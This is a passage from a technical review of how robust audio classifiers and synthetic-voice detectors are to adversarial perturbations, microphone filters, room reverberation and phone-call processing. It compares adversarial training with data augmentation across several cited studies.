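After waveform adversarial training, the detector caught only 12.4 per cent of synthetic voices under a waveform attack, compared with 66.1 per cent after augmentation alone. Successful adversarial training should have raised the detection rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform perturbations disturb most of the features that distinguish real from synthetic speech and so overburden the network. The training may also have been poor. Zhang and colleagues generally used only one or two attack steps per recording to save time, and they don't give the ε or step size for this version.

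The version of F-SAT that perturbs all frequencies suggests that waveform training failed under attack because the network was poorly trained. This version caught 79.5 per cent of synthetic voices under the waveform attack, so the same network can become robust to small perturbations that aren't confined to one band. But its accuracy on clean synthetic speech fell to 81.8 per cent, almost the same as after waveform training. Zhang and colleagues don't report corruption scores for the full-band version. Those scores would have been a better test of whether norm-bounded training helps with everyday changes.

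By contrast, *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022) reports that adversarial training made detectors more robust to many combinations of attacks, including attacks made with a different model. The result of Zhang and colleagues is therefore weak evidence against norm-bounded training in general.

### How demanding the tests were

Zhang and colleagues introduce the augmentation scheme together with their list of corruptions and describe it as drawing from "the available options", so training and test probably share most of their transformations. If so, the F1 of 0.860 measures robustness to changes the detector was trained on, and F1 could be much lower on new ones. When *DeePen* retrained detectors on echo, for example, their scores under other manipulations hardly changed. The extra gain from F-SAT doesn't depend on this overlap, because its perturbations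 resemble none of the corruptions. However, no version used adversarial training without augmentation, so the experiment shows what adversarial training adds to augmentation but not how well it would work alone.

The attacks in the table were mild. Each used two steps of 40 per cent of the permitted size, so a perturbation that started at zero could reach at most 80 per cent of the limit. The signal-to-noise ratio was 58.4 dB for the waveform attack and 68.7 dB for the magnitude attack. A five-step waveform attack did much more damage, reducing F-SAT's accuracy to 66.7 per cent on real speech and 80.9 per cent on synthetic speech. The model trained with augmentation alone did far worse, at 34.4 and 42.4 per cent. When the five-step attack changed only magnitudes between 4 and 8 kHz, as in training, F-SAT's accuracy was 96.2 per cent on real speech and 93.4 per cent on synthetic speech.

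A further result suggests that fooling the original RawNet3 hardly required a targeted attack. When Zhang and colleagues added waveform perturbations computed for a different model, it labelled every real recording correctly but detected only 17.3 per cent of the synthetic ones. It seems to have recognised synthetic voices by a cue so faint that almost any added noise could hide it. When trained with random augmentation, it detected 91.7 per cent under the same perturbations, so augmentation apparently removed most of this weakness.

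The choice of band also depends on the detector. In the first version of the paper, TE-ResNet, which works on spectral features, was most vulnerable at low frequencies. Applying F-SAT between 0 and 4 kHz raised its average accuracy under attack from 55.2 to 62.9 per cent, but its accuracy on clean real speech fell from 85.9 to 52.4 per cent. It would be of little use at that level, because it rejects nearly half of real speech.

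### Later comparisons

In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a detector built on Whisper, a pretrained speech recogniser. Their method uses five PGD steps to perturb the top quarter of Whisper's 80 mel bands directly, so it needs no conversion back to a waveform. They tested the detector on synthetic speech from commercial generators that were not used in training. The test conditions included added noise, speeds between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original, and volume changes of up to 15 dB.

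Under these distortions, the smaller of two models had an equal error rate of 3.57 per cent with neither method, 2.44 per cent with high-band adversarial training and 4.68 per cent with augmentation using the same kinds of distortion. The corresponding rates for the larger model were 3.18, 2.25 and 4.01 per cent. Augmentation also roughly doubled the smaller model's error rate on undistorted speech, from 1.19 to 2.33 per cent.

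Training on a distortion made the detector worse at handling it, which is odd and contradicts the large benefit that Zhang and colleagues found. Cui and colleagues argue that the distortions destroy useful cues across the whole recording. The strength of the distortions may also matter, since half speed is far outside the usual training range of 0.9 to 1.1 times normal speed. Cui and colleagues kept Whisper's encoder fixed, so augmentation could change only the later layers. They don't report variation between runs, and they give only a combined score for noise, speed and volume, so the results don't show whether high-band training helped with speed changes in particular.

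Cui and colleagues compared perturbations of different frequency bands under the same limit. On undistorted speech, perturbing the high band lowered the error from 1.19 to 0.91 per cent, while perturbing all bands gave 1.15 per cent and perturbing the low bands gave 1.28 per cent. Just training on an extra perturbed copy of each recording therefore doesn't explain the gain. The number of steps also mattered. For the larger model, one-step training raised the error from 0.95 to 1.02 per cent, while five-step training lowered it to 0.87 per cent.

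Alavi compared more kinds of training on a detector built from a pretrained speech model, with five training runs for each. Every version used a standard augmentation called RawBoost, which adds filtering and impulsive noise. Three versions also trained on random filters, on filters chosen to fool the detector, or on one-step adversarial noise in the waveform at 30 dB. These are the equal error rates in per cent:

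| Added training | Telephone and internet calls | Unfamiliar codecs | Recordings found online | Online recordings, filter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 37.2 |
| Random filters | 2.2 | 1.5 | 13.2 | 36.7 |
| Worst-case filters | 2.2 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 27.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 2.2 | 1.6 | 11.5 | 44.9 |

Training on adversarial noise did not help in any of these four tests, but it cut the error under filter attacks on a standard test collection from 14.0 to 6.4 per cent. The waveform training of Zhang and colleagues failed completely, so Alavi's result is somewhat better evidence that norm-bounded waveform training does little for everyday changes, though it comes from only one untuned setting. Training on filters also raised the error in the first three tests. Part of that increase may come from an additional loss that penalises differences between the detector's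 internal representations of filtered and unfiltered speech. Without this loss, the mildest random filters left the error on unfamiliar codecs at 1.1 per cent.

The choice of when to stop training had a larger effect than any of these methods. In a separate study with three runs per method, Alavi chose the stopping point by testing on speech generators absent from training. Training for the detector with only RawBoost then stopped after one pass through the data instead of about seven. Its error fell from 47.4 to 18.3 per cent under filter attack and from 10.5 to 5.1 per cent on unfiltered speech. The gain may be smaller on other collections, because Alavi used the same one to choose the stopping point and to measure the result, although with different speakers and generators. Even so, comparisons of training methods can mislead if some detectors overfit more than others to the generators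 used in training.

In *Teffic-Audio* (2026), using a more varied set of augmentations instead of RawBoost alone reduced the equal error rate over the combined test sets from 5.9 to 1.5 per cent. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) tested ten detectors under 18 corruptions and found that those built on large pretrained speech models were more robust, even though they had not been trained on the corruptions. Most of the ten handled noise well but performed poorly on compressed or modified recordings.

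Developers can also search for harmful combinations of everyday changes. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system that does this for a commercial detector at Resemble AI. The system tries sequences of codecs, noise, reverberation, dynamic range compression and simulated internet calls. It keeps those that change the detector's classification while leaving the speech intelligible and recognisable as the same speaker. One search works through the combinations systematically, and a second uses reinforcement learning to find longer sequences. The company then retrains the detector on the sequences that fooled it.

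## Microphone colouration: searching for the worst filter

Resemble AI's search for harmful chains of codecs and noise has to try one chain after another. Microphone colouration allows a more direct search, because a single gradient computation shows which way to adjust the gain in every frequency band. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) built such a search in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* and used it to attack two sound classifiers and then to train one of them.

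### One gain per band

Let x(i, j) be the spectrogram's value in band i at frame j. A filter is a list h with one gain per band, and the filtered spectrogram is

x′(i, j) = h_i · x(i, j), with 1 − ε ≤ h_i ≤ 1 + ε.

If every gain is 1, nothing changes. The gains stay constant over time, so a filter can make all of a recording's treble quieter but can't erase one syllable. The search is a form of projected gradient descent that starts with every gain at 1 and repeats the step

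h_i ← clip( h_i + α · sign( Σ_j ∂L/∂x′(i, j) ) )

until the label changes or the steps run out. The sum over frames combines all the gradients in a band into one vote for raising or lowering its gain, and the clipping keeps the gain within the limits.

The attacker chooses only one number per mel band, 128 for one network and 64 for the other, instead of one for every cell of the spectrogram. Interactive Audio Lab's *audio adversarial examples* describes a related attack whose filter can vary over time.

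If the spectrogram holds energies, a gain of h_i changes the level of its band by 10 · log₁₀(h_i) decibels:

| ε | Largest boost | Largest cut | Largest difference between neighbouring bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 dB | 0.5 dB | 0.9 dB |
| 0.3 | 1.1 dB | 1.5 dB | 2.7 dB |
| 0.5 | 1.8 dB | 3.0 dB | 4.8 dB |
| 0.9 | 2.8 dB | 10 dB | 12.8 dB |
| 1.0 | 3.0 dB | complete removal | no limit |

An ε of 0.3 is thus close to the 1.3 dB estimated for the speech and birdsong experiments, though in those experiments every cell could vary independently. At large ε, the filter can cut a band far more than it can boost it. A limit set in decibels would allow equal cuts and boosts.

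### Attacks on ordinary networks

Dettmer and colleagues attacked PaSST, a transformer, and CNN14, a convolutional network. Both were pretrained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. The researchers fine-tuned five copies of each network, using different random seeds, on each of three datasets: ESC-50, with 50 classes of environmental sound; SpeechCommands, with 35 spoken words; and NSynth, with about 306,000 notes from musical instruments. During fine-tuning, they changed the volume of recordings, shifted them in time, mixed pairs of them and used SpecAugment to mask strips of their spectrograms, but they did not apply random filters.

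Both networks lost much of their accuracy on all three datasets, even at small ε. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves. ESC-50 was the most vulnerable and gave the least consistent results across the five copies, perhaps because it leaves only 1,200 clips for training.

In five of the six combinations, the gradient search found harmful filters significantly more often than a random search within the same limits. The exception was CNN14 on NSynth. Dettmer and colleagues don't say how many random filters they tried, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. But even a small advantage means that the gradients, added up over time, still give the search a useful direction.

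At ε = 1, the worst filter sets every gain to zero. This makes all clips identical, so the network must give them all the same label. On ESC-50, which has 50 equally common classes, accuracy would then be 2 per cent. Neither search found this filter reliably, so the measured accuracies overestimate worst-case accuracy at ε = 1. They may also do so at smaller values, where the worst filter is unknown.

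### Training on the worst filter

Dettmer and colleagues adversarially trained only PaSST. On each dataset, they trained one network for each ε from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, and attacked all of them with the same kind of filter search. Even the networks trained at small ε were much more accurate under attack than the ordinary ones, though accuracy still declined once the attack's ε exceeded the training ε. Networks with higher accuracy under strong attacks lost some accuracy on unfiltered sound. The researchers call this loss minor, and it stayed within reasonable limits for small ε.

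The training took up to ten times as long on the two larger datasets, because every batch needs its own search. The ESC-50 example in the released code, ADA-research's *Filter-based Adversarial Examples for Audio Models*, uses ten steps and ten restarts at ε = 0.5.

The experiment doesn't include networks trained on random filters without any search, an approach that wouldn't need ten times the training time. The ordinary networks were trained without filters, so part of the improvement may come simply from including filters in training. The networks trained with the search were also tested with that same search, and a different method of finding filters might have exposed more weaknesses.

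### Before or after the logarithm

Multiplying a band by a constant imitates a microphone only if the band holds energies rather than their logarithms. PaSST and CNN14 both take log energies as input, and Dettmer and colleagues don't say whether they apply the gains before or after taking the logarithm. They justify their method by noting that multiplying a spectrum is equivalent to convolving the waveform, which fits only if the gains are applied before the logarithm.

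The version of PaSST's input stage in bacpipe, a software package for analysing animal sounds, takes the natural logarithm of each energy, adds 4.5 and divides by 5, so the results can be positive or negative. Applying the gain after these steps would have a very different effect. A gain of 1.1 would move one cell from 0.5 to 0.55, making it about 1.1 dB louder, and another from −0.5 to −0.55, making it about 1.1 dB quieter. That would increase the contrast between loud and quiet moments within a band, which no fixed microphone response can do. The decibel figures in the table would not apply either.

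The update formula also depends on this choice. If the gains multiply energies and the gradients refer to the logarithms, the plain sum over frames gives exactly the right direction (apart from a tiny constant that the software adds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero). If gains and gradients refer to the same numbers, as the formula is written, the chain rule requires each gradient to be weighted by the cell's value:

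∂L/∂h_i = Σ_j x(i, j) · ∂L/∂x′(i, j).

Suppose a band has a value of 100 in one frame and 1 in another, with gradients of −0.01 and +0.02. The gradients add up to +0.01, so a search that uses their plain sum raises the gain. But raising the gain lowers the loss, because the sum is −0.98 when each gradient is weighted by the band's value. Such a search would underestimate how much damage filters can do.

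### Jagged filters and smooth ones

Dettmer and colleagues present their filters as an approximation of different microphones and recording setups. The size of the changes is plausible, since consumer microphones easily differ by a few decibels, but their shape is less so, because the search can boost one band and cut the next.

Some of these filters can't exist, because neighbouring mel bands overlap. A pure tone halfway between the centres of two bands contributes equally to both, and any real filter changes the tone by a single factor, so it changes both bands equally. But the search can raise one band by 1.8 dB and lower the other by 3 dB.

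Very narrow changes can also disappear when software saves the sound. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) describes a search that changed the output of music genre classifiers in 99 per cent of cases by altering at most 1,000 of some 240,000 individual frequency components. Converting the sound to the whole numbers that a WAV file stores erased many of the changes. A gain on a whole mel band is much broader, so this problem probably affects Dettmer's filters less.

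One remedy is to search over gains at only a few frequencies and join them with straight lines. The gradient for each chosen gain is then a weighted sum of the gradients for the bands around it, so the search works as before. Dettmer and colleagues suggest using fewer bands, and also restricting the search to a fixed set of filters that model particular devices. *Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification via Impulse Response Augmentation* (2023) already uses such a set, training classifiers with 66 measured responses of vintage microphones. With only 66 candidates, a program could find the worst one for each clip by trying them all, without using gradients.

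### High-pass and low-pass filters

In *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound*, Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested simpler filters without searching for the worst one. They used two pretrained networks, OpenL3 and YAMNet, to compute embeddings of unaltered city sounds, and trained a small classifier on those embeddings. Then they altered the recordings with high-pass filters (cutoffs from 100 Hz to 4 kHz), low-pass filters (cutoffs from 8 kHz down to 400 Hz), volume increases of 3 to 30 dB, and reverberation.

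Both networks were more robust to changes in volume and reverberation than to filters, but this comparison depends heavily on the range of settings chosen. A low-pass filter at 400 Hz removes most of what distinguishes a siren from a drill, and few working microphones filter sound that severely. Volume changes began to do more harm at 10 dB, which the researchers attribute to clipping.

OpenL3 was surprisingly sensitive to low-pass filters. It was trained to match the sound of videos to their pictures, and Srivastava and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut. Heavily compressed videos lack high frequencies and have blocky pictures, so a lack of high frequencies helps to predict a blocky picture. If they are right, the weakness comes from the training task, and a network trained on a different task might not have it. Even so, OpenL3's worst accuracy was higher than YAMNet's.

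Srivastava and colleagues also found that the Fréchet distance between the embeddings of original and altered recordings followed the loss of accuracy more closely than two other distances. Computing it requires no labels. They suggest setting the strength of training filters at the point where this distance starts to rise steeply.

### The same sounds on seven devices

Recordings from real devices offer a more direct test. For *Microphone Conversion*, Ryu, Oh and colleagues (2024) recorded 75 kinds of sound in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs nearly all echoes. Several devices recorded each sound at the same time, so differences between the recordings come mostly from the devices. A classifier trained on an iPhone 14 had an F1 score of 0.982 on that phone but averaged only 0.503 on six other devices. These are the scores after adding various methods to the iPhone training:

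| Added to training | Average F1, six other devices | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.503 | 0.248 |
| SpecAugment | 0.445 | 0.214 |
| Mixtures of recordings | 0.453 | 0.213 |
| Pitch shifts | 0.531 | 0.221 |
| Reverberation | 0.702 | 0.360 |
| White noise | 0.705 | 0.565 |
| Random filters | 0.792 | 0.586 |
| Freq-MixStyle | 0.855 | 0.795 |
| Microphone conversion | 0.907 | 0.859 |

SpecAugment and mixing recordings, two of the methods that Dettmer and colleagues used for their ordinary networks, did not help here. Random filters helped a lot, required no search, and barely changed the score on the iPhone itself. They worked far better on some devices than on others, with scores of 0.964 on a Galaxy S22 phone and 0.586 on a Galaxy Tab A8 tablet. Noise training also helped a good deal, so the devices probably differ in more than their frequency response. Other likely differences are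 their hiss and built-in sound processing.

Freq-MixStyle blends each frequency band's average level and spread with those of another recording, in effect applying a filter taken from real data. Microphone conversion trains a network to make iPhone spectrograms look like those from another device. It needs unlabelled recordings from every target device, whereas the other methods used only iPhone recordings, so its lead over them is partly due to extra data.

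In a follow-up, *Unified Microphone Conversion*, Ryu, Oh and colleagues (2024) replaced the separate conversion networks with a single one that also takes the difference between two devices' frequency responses as input. They compared measured differences with artificial ones, made by choosing random values at a few frequencies and joining them with straight lines. The F1 score, averaged over all pairs of different devices, was 0.889 with measured differences and 0.869 with artificial ones. Most of the gap came from classifiers trained on one laptop, the LG Gram, which scored 0.863 with measured differences and 0.770 with artificial ones. The artificial differences therefore seem to cover much of the variation between real devices, at least when they are applied by a network that has learned from those devices.

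All these scores may be somewhat high, because a test segment may share half its sound with a training segment. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping segments of 0.93 seconds before dividing them into training and test sets. This overlap affects all the methods, and the drop from 0.982 to 0.503 is far too large for it to explain.

Nobody has tested Dettmer's adversarially trained networks on recordings like these. The closest evidence comes from Alavi's synthetic-speech detectors. Training them on worst-case filters helped against filter attacks but slightly raised their error on real telephone and internet calls.

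### Proving robustness to a filter

A harmful filter may exist even if a search fails to find one. Verification programs can rule this out by calculating bounds on the network's output that hold for every allowed input. These programs usually take a separate range for each input value, which doesn't describe a filter because a filter changes many values together.

Duong, Le and colleagues, in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, get around this by adding a layer in front of the classifier. For one recording x and one fixed filter P, the new layer computes

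x′ = x + z · (P ∗ x − x),

where z runs from 0 (no filter) to 1 (full filter). Both x and P ∗ x are known in advance, so the verifier has to consider only a single unknown number. The researchers applied this to small networks that recognise spoken commands from the waveform, using low-pass, high-pass and echo filters. These are the outcomes for 360 problems at each strength:

| Range of z | Proved robust | Found a counterexample | Ran out of time |
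|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 349 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 to 1 | 296 | 45 | 19 |

Each proof covers one recording and every strength of one filter, including values that a grid search would skip. It does not cover filters of a different shape. Verifying Dettmer's whole set of filters would require handling 128 unknown gains and the logarithm. The earlier *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) carried proofs through the Fourier and mel steps for small networks that recognise spoken digits and commands.

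Research on images now covers broader sets of changes. Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio (2025), in *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, set limits on a picture's frequency components and add a layer that turns these back into pixels. Training networks against the calculated worst case increased verified robustness by up to 50 per cent. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, verify networks against blurs such as camera shake. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* combines blurs with independent noise, much as a microphone combines colouration with hiss. The main obstacle to doing the same for PaSST is its size. It has more than 80 million weights, while the spoken-command networks that Duong and colleagues verified have fewer than 60,000.

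## Sound recognition in reverberant rooms

Dettmer and colleagues justify their constant gains by noting that a room's resonances don't change within a short recording. But a room also prolongs every sound, which constant gains can't imitate. Classifiers trained on dry recordings often lose much of their accuracy even in mildly reverberant rooms. The usual remedy is to train on reverberant recordings. Adversarial training is almost untested for this problem.

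### How sound leaks into later frames

Because a room's response lasts for dozens of frames, each frame of a reverberant recording also receives what remains of earlier ones. To a good approximation, the recording's short-time Fourier transform is

Y(m, k) = Σ H(p, k) · X(m − p, k), summed over p from 0 upwards,

where X is the transform of the dry sound, m numbers the frames, k numbers the frequencies, and H(p, k) describes what the room returns p frames later. For a microphone, only the term with p = 0 matters.

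The later terms weaken slowly. In the kitchen with an RT60 of 0.34 seconds, a sound is only 18 dB weaker a tenth of a second after it stops. In the tiled kitchen, with an RT60 of one second, it is only 6 dB weaker. When keystrokes follow each other quickly, the reverberation from one therefore partly fills the silence before the next.

Reverberation also differs from background noise because it depends on the sound. Speaking louder beside a fan improves the signal-to-noise ratio but leaves the direct-to-reverberant ratio unchanged, because the echoes grow by the same amount. The reverberant tail consists of delayed copies of the sound, so most of its energy falls in the frequency bands that the sound has just occupied. For example, the hiss of the "s" in "seven" lingers in the high bands during the vowel that follows.

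Subtracting each band's average removes a microphone's colouration but leaves the tail in place. Inverting the convolution would remove the tail, but requires the exact response between that source and that microphone. In *Room adaptive conditioning method for sound event classification in reverberant environments*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) tried the inversion with a response measured elsewhere in the same room. Their classifier was less accurate than with no correction.

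When the reverberant tail carries as much energy as the direct sound (a direct-to-reverberant ratio of 0 dB), it changes the waveform about 37 times as much as the PGD attack on the speaker recogniser does. If the ratio is 0 dB at one metre, the microphone would have to be within 3 centimetres of the speaker's mouth for the reverberation to be as small as that attack.

The change is large on the log-mel spectrogram too. Suppose the dry recording is 40 dB quieter a tenth of a second after a loud, steady sound stops. In the less reverberant kitchen, at the same ratio of 0 dB, the reverberant tail raises the level at that moment by about 22 dB. By comparison, the classifiers in the speech and birdsong experiments were trained on changes of roughly 1.3 dB per cell.

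### A controlled test with measured responses

In *The effect of room acoustics on audio event classification* (2019), Emmanouilidou and Gamper measured how much accuracy a classifier loses as reverberation increases. They convolved each of the 2,000 clips in ESC-50 with five responses from a collection of 11,684 measured room responses, which gave 10,000 reverberant clips.

The impulse responses cover reverberation times from 0.25 to 4 seconds and direct-to-reverberant ratios from −12 to 6 dB, and were chosen so that the two vary independently. Large rooms often have both a long reverberation time and distant sources, which would otherwise make the two effects hard to separate.

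A convolutional network with ten convolutional layers classified 1.5-second segments. The researchers trained it with and without the reverberant clips and tested both versions on both kinds of sound:

| Training | Accuracy on original clips | Accuracy on reverberant clips |
|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 68.1% | 45.6% |
| Original and reverberant clips | 71.2% | 62.4% |

Reverberation lowered the first network's accuracy by 22.5 percentage points. Adding reverberant clips to training restored 16.8 of those points, about three quarters, and also improved accuracy on the original clips. Part of the improvement on the original clips may come from longer training, since the network processed about one and a half times as many examples in total.

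For the network trained only on original clips, accuracy fell by about 10 points between the shortest and longest reverberation times, and by a similar amount between the highest and lowest direct-to-reverberant ratios. Both drops are smaller than the average loss, so the network already did badly at the shortest reverberation times. But accuracy at those times is averaged over near and distant sources, so the results don't show how the network would do in a small room with the microphone close to the source.

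The 62.4 per cent figure may overstate performance in unfamiliar rooms. Emmanouilidou and Gamper separated training clips from test clips but don't mention separating the rooms. Collections of measured responses often hold thousands of similar responses from only a dozen or so rooms, according to *Gencho* (2026), which presents a system for generating room responses. A test clip could therefore have nearly the same reverberation as a training clip.

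### Clicks, sirens and voices

The loss for individual classes ranged from almost nothing to about 50 points. Clock ticks, keyboard typing, mouse clicks, door knocks and footsteps were among the eight classes that lost the most. Sirens lost the least, followed by helicopters and crowing roosters.

Differences in how long each sound's identifying features last explain much of this pattern. A mouse click is over within milliseconds, and the network can recognise it by its abrupt start and the silence afterwards, but reverberation fills that silence. A siren changes pitch over seconds, so half a second of reverberation only slightly blurs its rise and fall.

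Some classes don't fit this pattern. Sea waves, rain and pouring water were also among the eight worst, while water drops were among the least affected. Rain and pouring water consist of many small impacts, which reverberation may blur into a smoother noise. Emmanouilidou and Gamper point out that recordings of sea waves normally contain no room reverberation. The network may have learned to associate its absence with the sea, and adding reverberation would remove this cue, which has little to do with the waves themselves.

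Bibbó, Cieciura and Plumbley (2025), in *Room Acoustics and Microphone Characteristics Show Systematic Impact on Sound Event Recognition*, found a similar contrast in four real rooms with reverberation times between 0.27 and 0.78 seconds. They tested two CNN14-type networks with four microphones. Long reverberation cut detection of impulsive sounds such as door knocks by about 50 per cent, but the networks still detected speech and music in more than 90 per cent of frames. The city-sound classifiers of Srivastava and colleagues, which coped better with reverberation than with filters, also had to recognise many sustained sounds.

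Detecting speech is much easier than transcribing it. Syllables rise and fall a few times a second, and that pattern is enough to show that someone is talking. A transcript depends on individual speech sounds, many of which last less than a tenth of a second, and in an ordinary room the reverberation from one sound overlaps the next. A speech recogniser can therefore fail on a recording that a sound-event classifier correctly labels "speech".

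The time scale doesn't explain every difference, because models built for the same task can differ greatly. *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (2025) tested two networks that search a collection for recordings of a given voice. ECAPA-TDNN remained accurate at reverberation times below one second, but TitaNet failed badly above 0.25 seconds, even though a voice's identity is spread over a whole utterance, which might be expected to help both networks tolerate reverberation. Reverberation was also harder to handle than the other kinds of noise and distortion in that study.

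### Training on measured and simulated rooms

Measuring responses in many rooms is slow, so developers often simulate them with the image method. It treats each reflection as sound from a mirror image of the source behind the wall. For a rectangular room, the response is

h(t) = Σ ( β^b / (4πd) ) · δ(t − d/c), summed over the mirror images,

where d is an image's distance from the microphone, b is the number of walls the sound has bounced off, c is the speed of sound, and δ is a very short click. If the walls absorb a fraction a of the energy, β = √(1 − a). With a = 0.3, a reflection that bounces once and travels 5 metres arrives 12 milliseconds after direct sound that travels 1 metre, and is about 16 dB weaker.

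Ko, Peddinti and colleagues compared 325 measured room impulse responses with simulated ones in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*. They simulated 200 small, 200 medium and 200 large rooms, with 100 responses in each room. Every wall of a simulated room had the same absorption. When they compared a simulated response directly with a measured one, the simulated response lacked the rich late reverberation of the measured one.

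They trained recognisers on telephone conversations and tested them on distant speech and on ordinary telephone speech. All versions had the same total amount of training. These are the word error rates in per cent, with medium rooms wherever the responses are simulated:

| Training speech | Distant speech | Telephone speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.3 | 15.4 |
| Simulated rooms only | 39.3 | 16.4 |
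| Clean and simulated rooms | 40.4 | 14.9 |
| Clean and measured rooms | 38.6 | 14.9 |
| Clean and measured rooms, diffuse noise | 35.9 | 15.2 |
| Clean and measured rooms, point-source noise | 34.7 | 15.1 |
| Clean and simulated rooms, point-source noise | 34.9 | 15.0 |

Adding reverberation to the training data accounted for most of the improvement. Measured room responses alone lowered the error on distant speech by 17.7 points, and point-source noise lowered it by another 3.9. Training only on reverberant speech made the recogniser worse on telephone calls, but mixing in clean speech prevented this and brought a small gain.

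Without added noise, measured rooms gave results 1.8 points better than simulated medium-sized rooms. Simulating small rooms instead, with walls 1 to 10 metres long, reduced the gap to 0.8 points, so part of it came from the choice of room sizes rather than the simulation method. With point-source noise, the gap was only 0.2 points, possibly because the noise hides the faint late reverberation that the simulation gets wrong.

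Simulation also helped when real distant recordings were available. On a collection of meetings, the researchers reduced the word error rate from 45.2 to 42.6 per cent by adding artificially reverberated headset speech to training data from a single distant microphone. The network's design can matter as well as its data. Peddinti, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained on 5,500 hours of simulated reverberant speech and chose a type of network that can relate sounds some distance apart in time, which is necessary to account for a long reverberation tail.

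For sound events, simulated rooms left a larger gap. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 classes of sound from an anechoic chamber, with and without reverberation from nine simulated rooms. Then they played the test sounds through a loudspeaker in a real corridor and a real boardroom and recorded them again. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Anechoic | Corridor | Boardroom |
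|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sounds | 98.9 | 56.2 | 58.7 |
| Simulated rooms | 99.4 | 79.0 | 73.0 |
| Simulated rooms, with the room response as an extra input | 99.4 | 84.4 | 78.5 |

The corridor and boardroom have reverberation times of only 0.20 and 0.22 seconds. When Lee and colleagues instead convolved the test sounds with measured responses from rooms at 0.27 and 0.29 seconds, the network trained on simulated rooms was more than 98 per cent accurate. It did far worse on the real recordings, even though they had slightly less reverberation than the artificial ones. The loudspeaker, the recording microphone, background noise and a lower direct-to-reverberant ratio could all contribute to this gap. A test that only convolves clean recordings with room responses can therefore overestimate accuracy in a real room.

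The network in the bottom row takes a response from the room as a second input and uses it to scale and shift its description of the sound. The response can come from any point in the room, so the owner of a fixed device could measure it once. When the researchers supplied responses from the wrong rooms, accuracy fell least if the wrong room's reverberation time was similar to the true room's, so a rough estimate of that time might be enough.

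### Searching for the worst room

*I Can Hear You* comes closest to testing adversarial training in reverberation. Its list of corruptions for synthetic-speech detectors includes a room simulator, but it shows the result for simulated rooms only as a point on a chart. The adversarially trained detectors were also trained with random augmentation, which probably included the same simulator, so the result is weak evidence of what adversarial training contributes.

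*AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) optimises reverberation itself to attack speech systems. The attack divides speech into its individual sounds and convolves each with a separate impulse response. It starts from a measured response and adjusts it by gradient descent until the system gives the output the attacker wants, with a penalty for straying far from the original. The attack succeeded in 95 to 99 per cent of attempts against a keyword spotter, a speaker recogniser and a speech recogniser. Most of the adjustment was in the late, quiet part of the response.

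The altered speech can sound like speech in a room, but a real room's response doesn't change from one speech sound to the next. The attack therefore shows that reverberation-like changes can fool these systems, but not that a real room would. Its designers call adversarial training a promising defence, though they didn't test it and expect attackers to find ways around it.

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) uses realistic simulated rooms, drawn at random, to search for one added signal that still fools a recogniser after reverberation. The corresponding defence would leave out the added signal and train the classifier on each recording as it sounds in the room that most harms recognition.

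No published study appears to have trained an audio classifier this way. A simulated rectangular room has ten parameters: three dimensions, one absorption value, and three coordinates each for the source and the microphone. A full grid with ten values per parameter would contain ten billion rooms, but a developer could instead train on the worst of ten random draws, as Engstrom and colleagues did for images. Another option is to take a measured response and vary only its reverberation time and direct-to-reverberant ratio, which *Gencho* varies at random to augment its training data. Five values of each would give 25 candidates, few enough to try them all.

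Searching for the worst room may add little to ordinary augmentation. In Emmanouilidou and Gamper's results, accuracy tends to fall as reverberation time rises and as the direct sound weakens. The worst room would therefore usually be the one with the longest reverberation and the most distant source, which a developer could choose without searching. Training mainly on such rooms could also reduce accuracy on dry sound, as training only on reverberant speech did for Ko's recogniser. A search would be more useful if the worst room differed a lot between recordings, which nobody seems to have measured.

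## Phone calls and compression

A bank can use a synthetic-speech detector to catch fraudsters who call with cloned voices, but a phone processes each voice before it reaches the detector. Unlike a room, which applies the same response to loud and quiet sounds, a phone changes its processing from moment to moment. It also removes part of the spectrum and sends only an approximation of the rest.

### From the caller to the bank

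When a caller says "seven", the phone and the network process the word in roughly this order:

1. Automatic gain control turns quiet speech up and loud speech down. On the log-mel spectrogram, this adds the same number of decibels to every band in a column, and the number drifts over time.
2. Noise suppression estimates the background noise and turns down the cells where it is strong. A classic rule multiplies the amplitude in each cell by P_x / (P_x + P_n), where P_x is the power of the voice and P_n that of the noise. A cell in which the voice is a hundred times as powerful as the noise hardly changes, while one in which the voice has a tenth of the noise's power becomes 21 dB quieter.
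3. On a narrowband call, a filter keeps only about 300 to 3,400 Hz. Of the 128 mel bands for "seven", roughly the top 38 and the bottom 18 fall almost silent, and most of the hiss of the "s" disappears.
4. A speech codec compresses the result, typically in pieces of 20 milliseconds.
5. The network loses some of the packets that carry these pieces. With one piece per packet and a loss of 1 per cent, a piece goes missing every two seconds on average.
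6. The decoder rebuilds the waveform and fills the gaps by continuing the sound that came before. Some apps also guess the missing high frequencies, a step called bandwidth extension.

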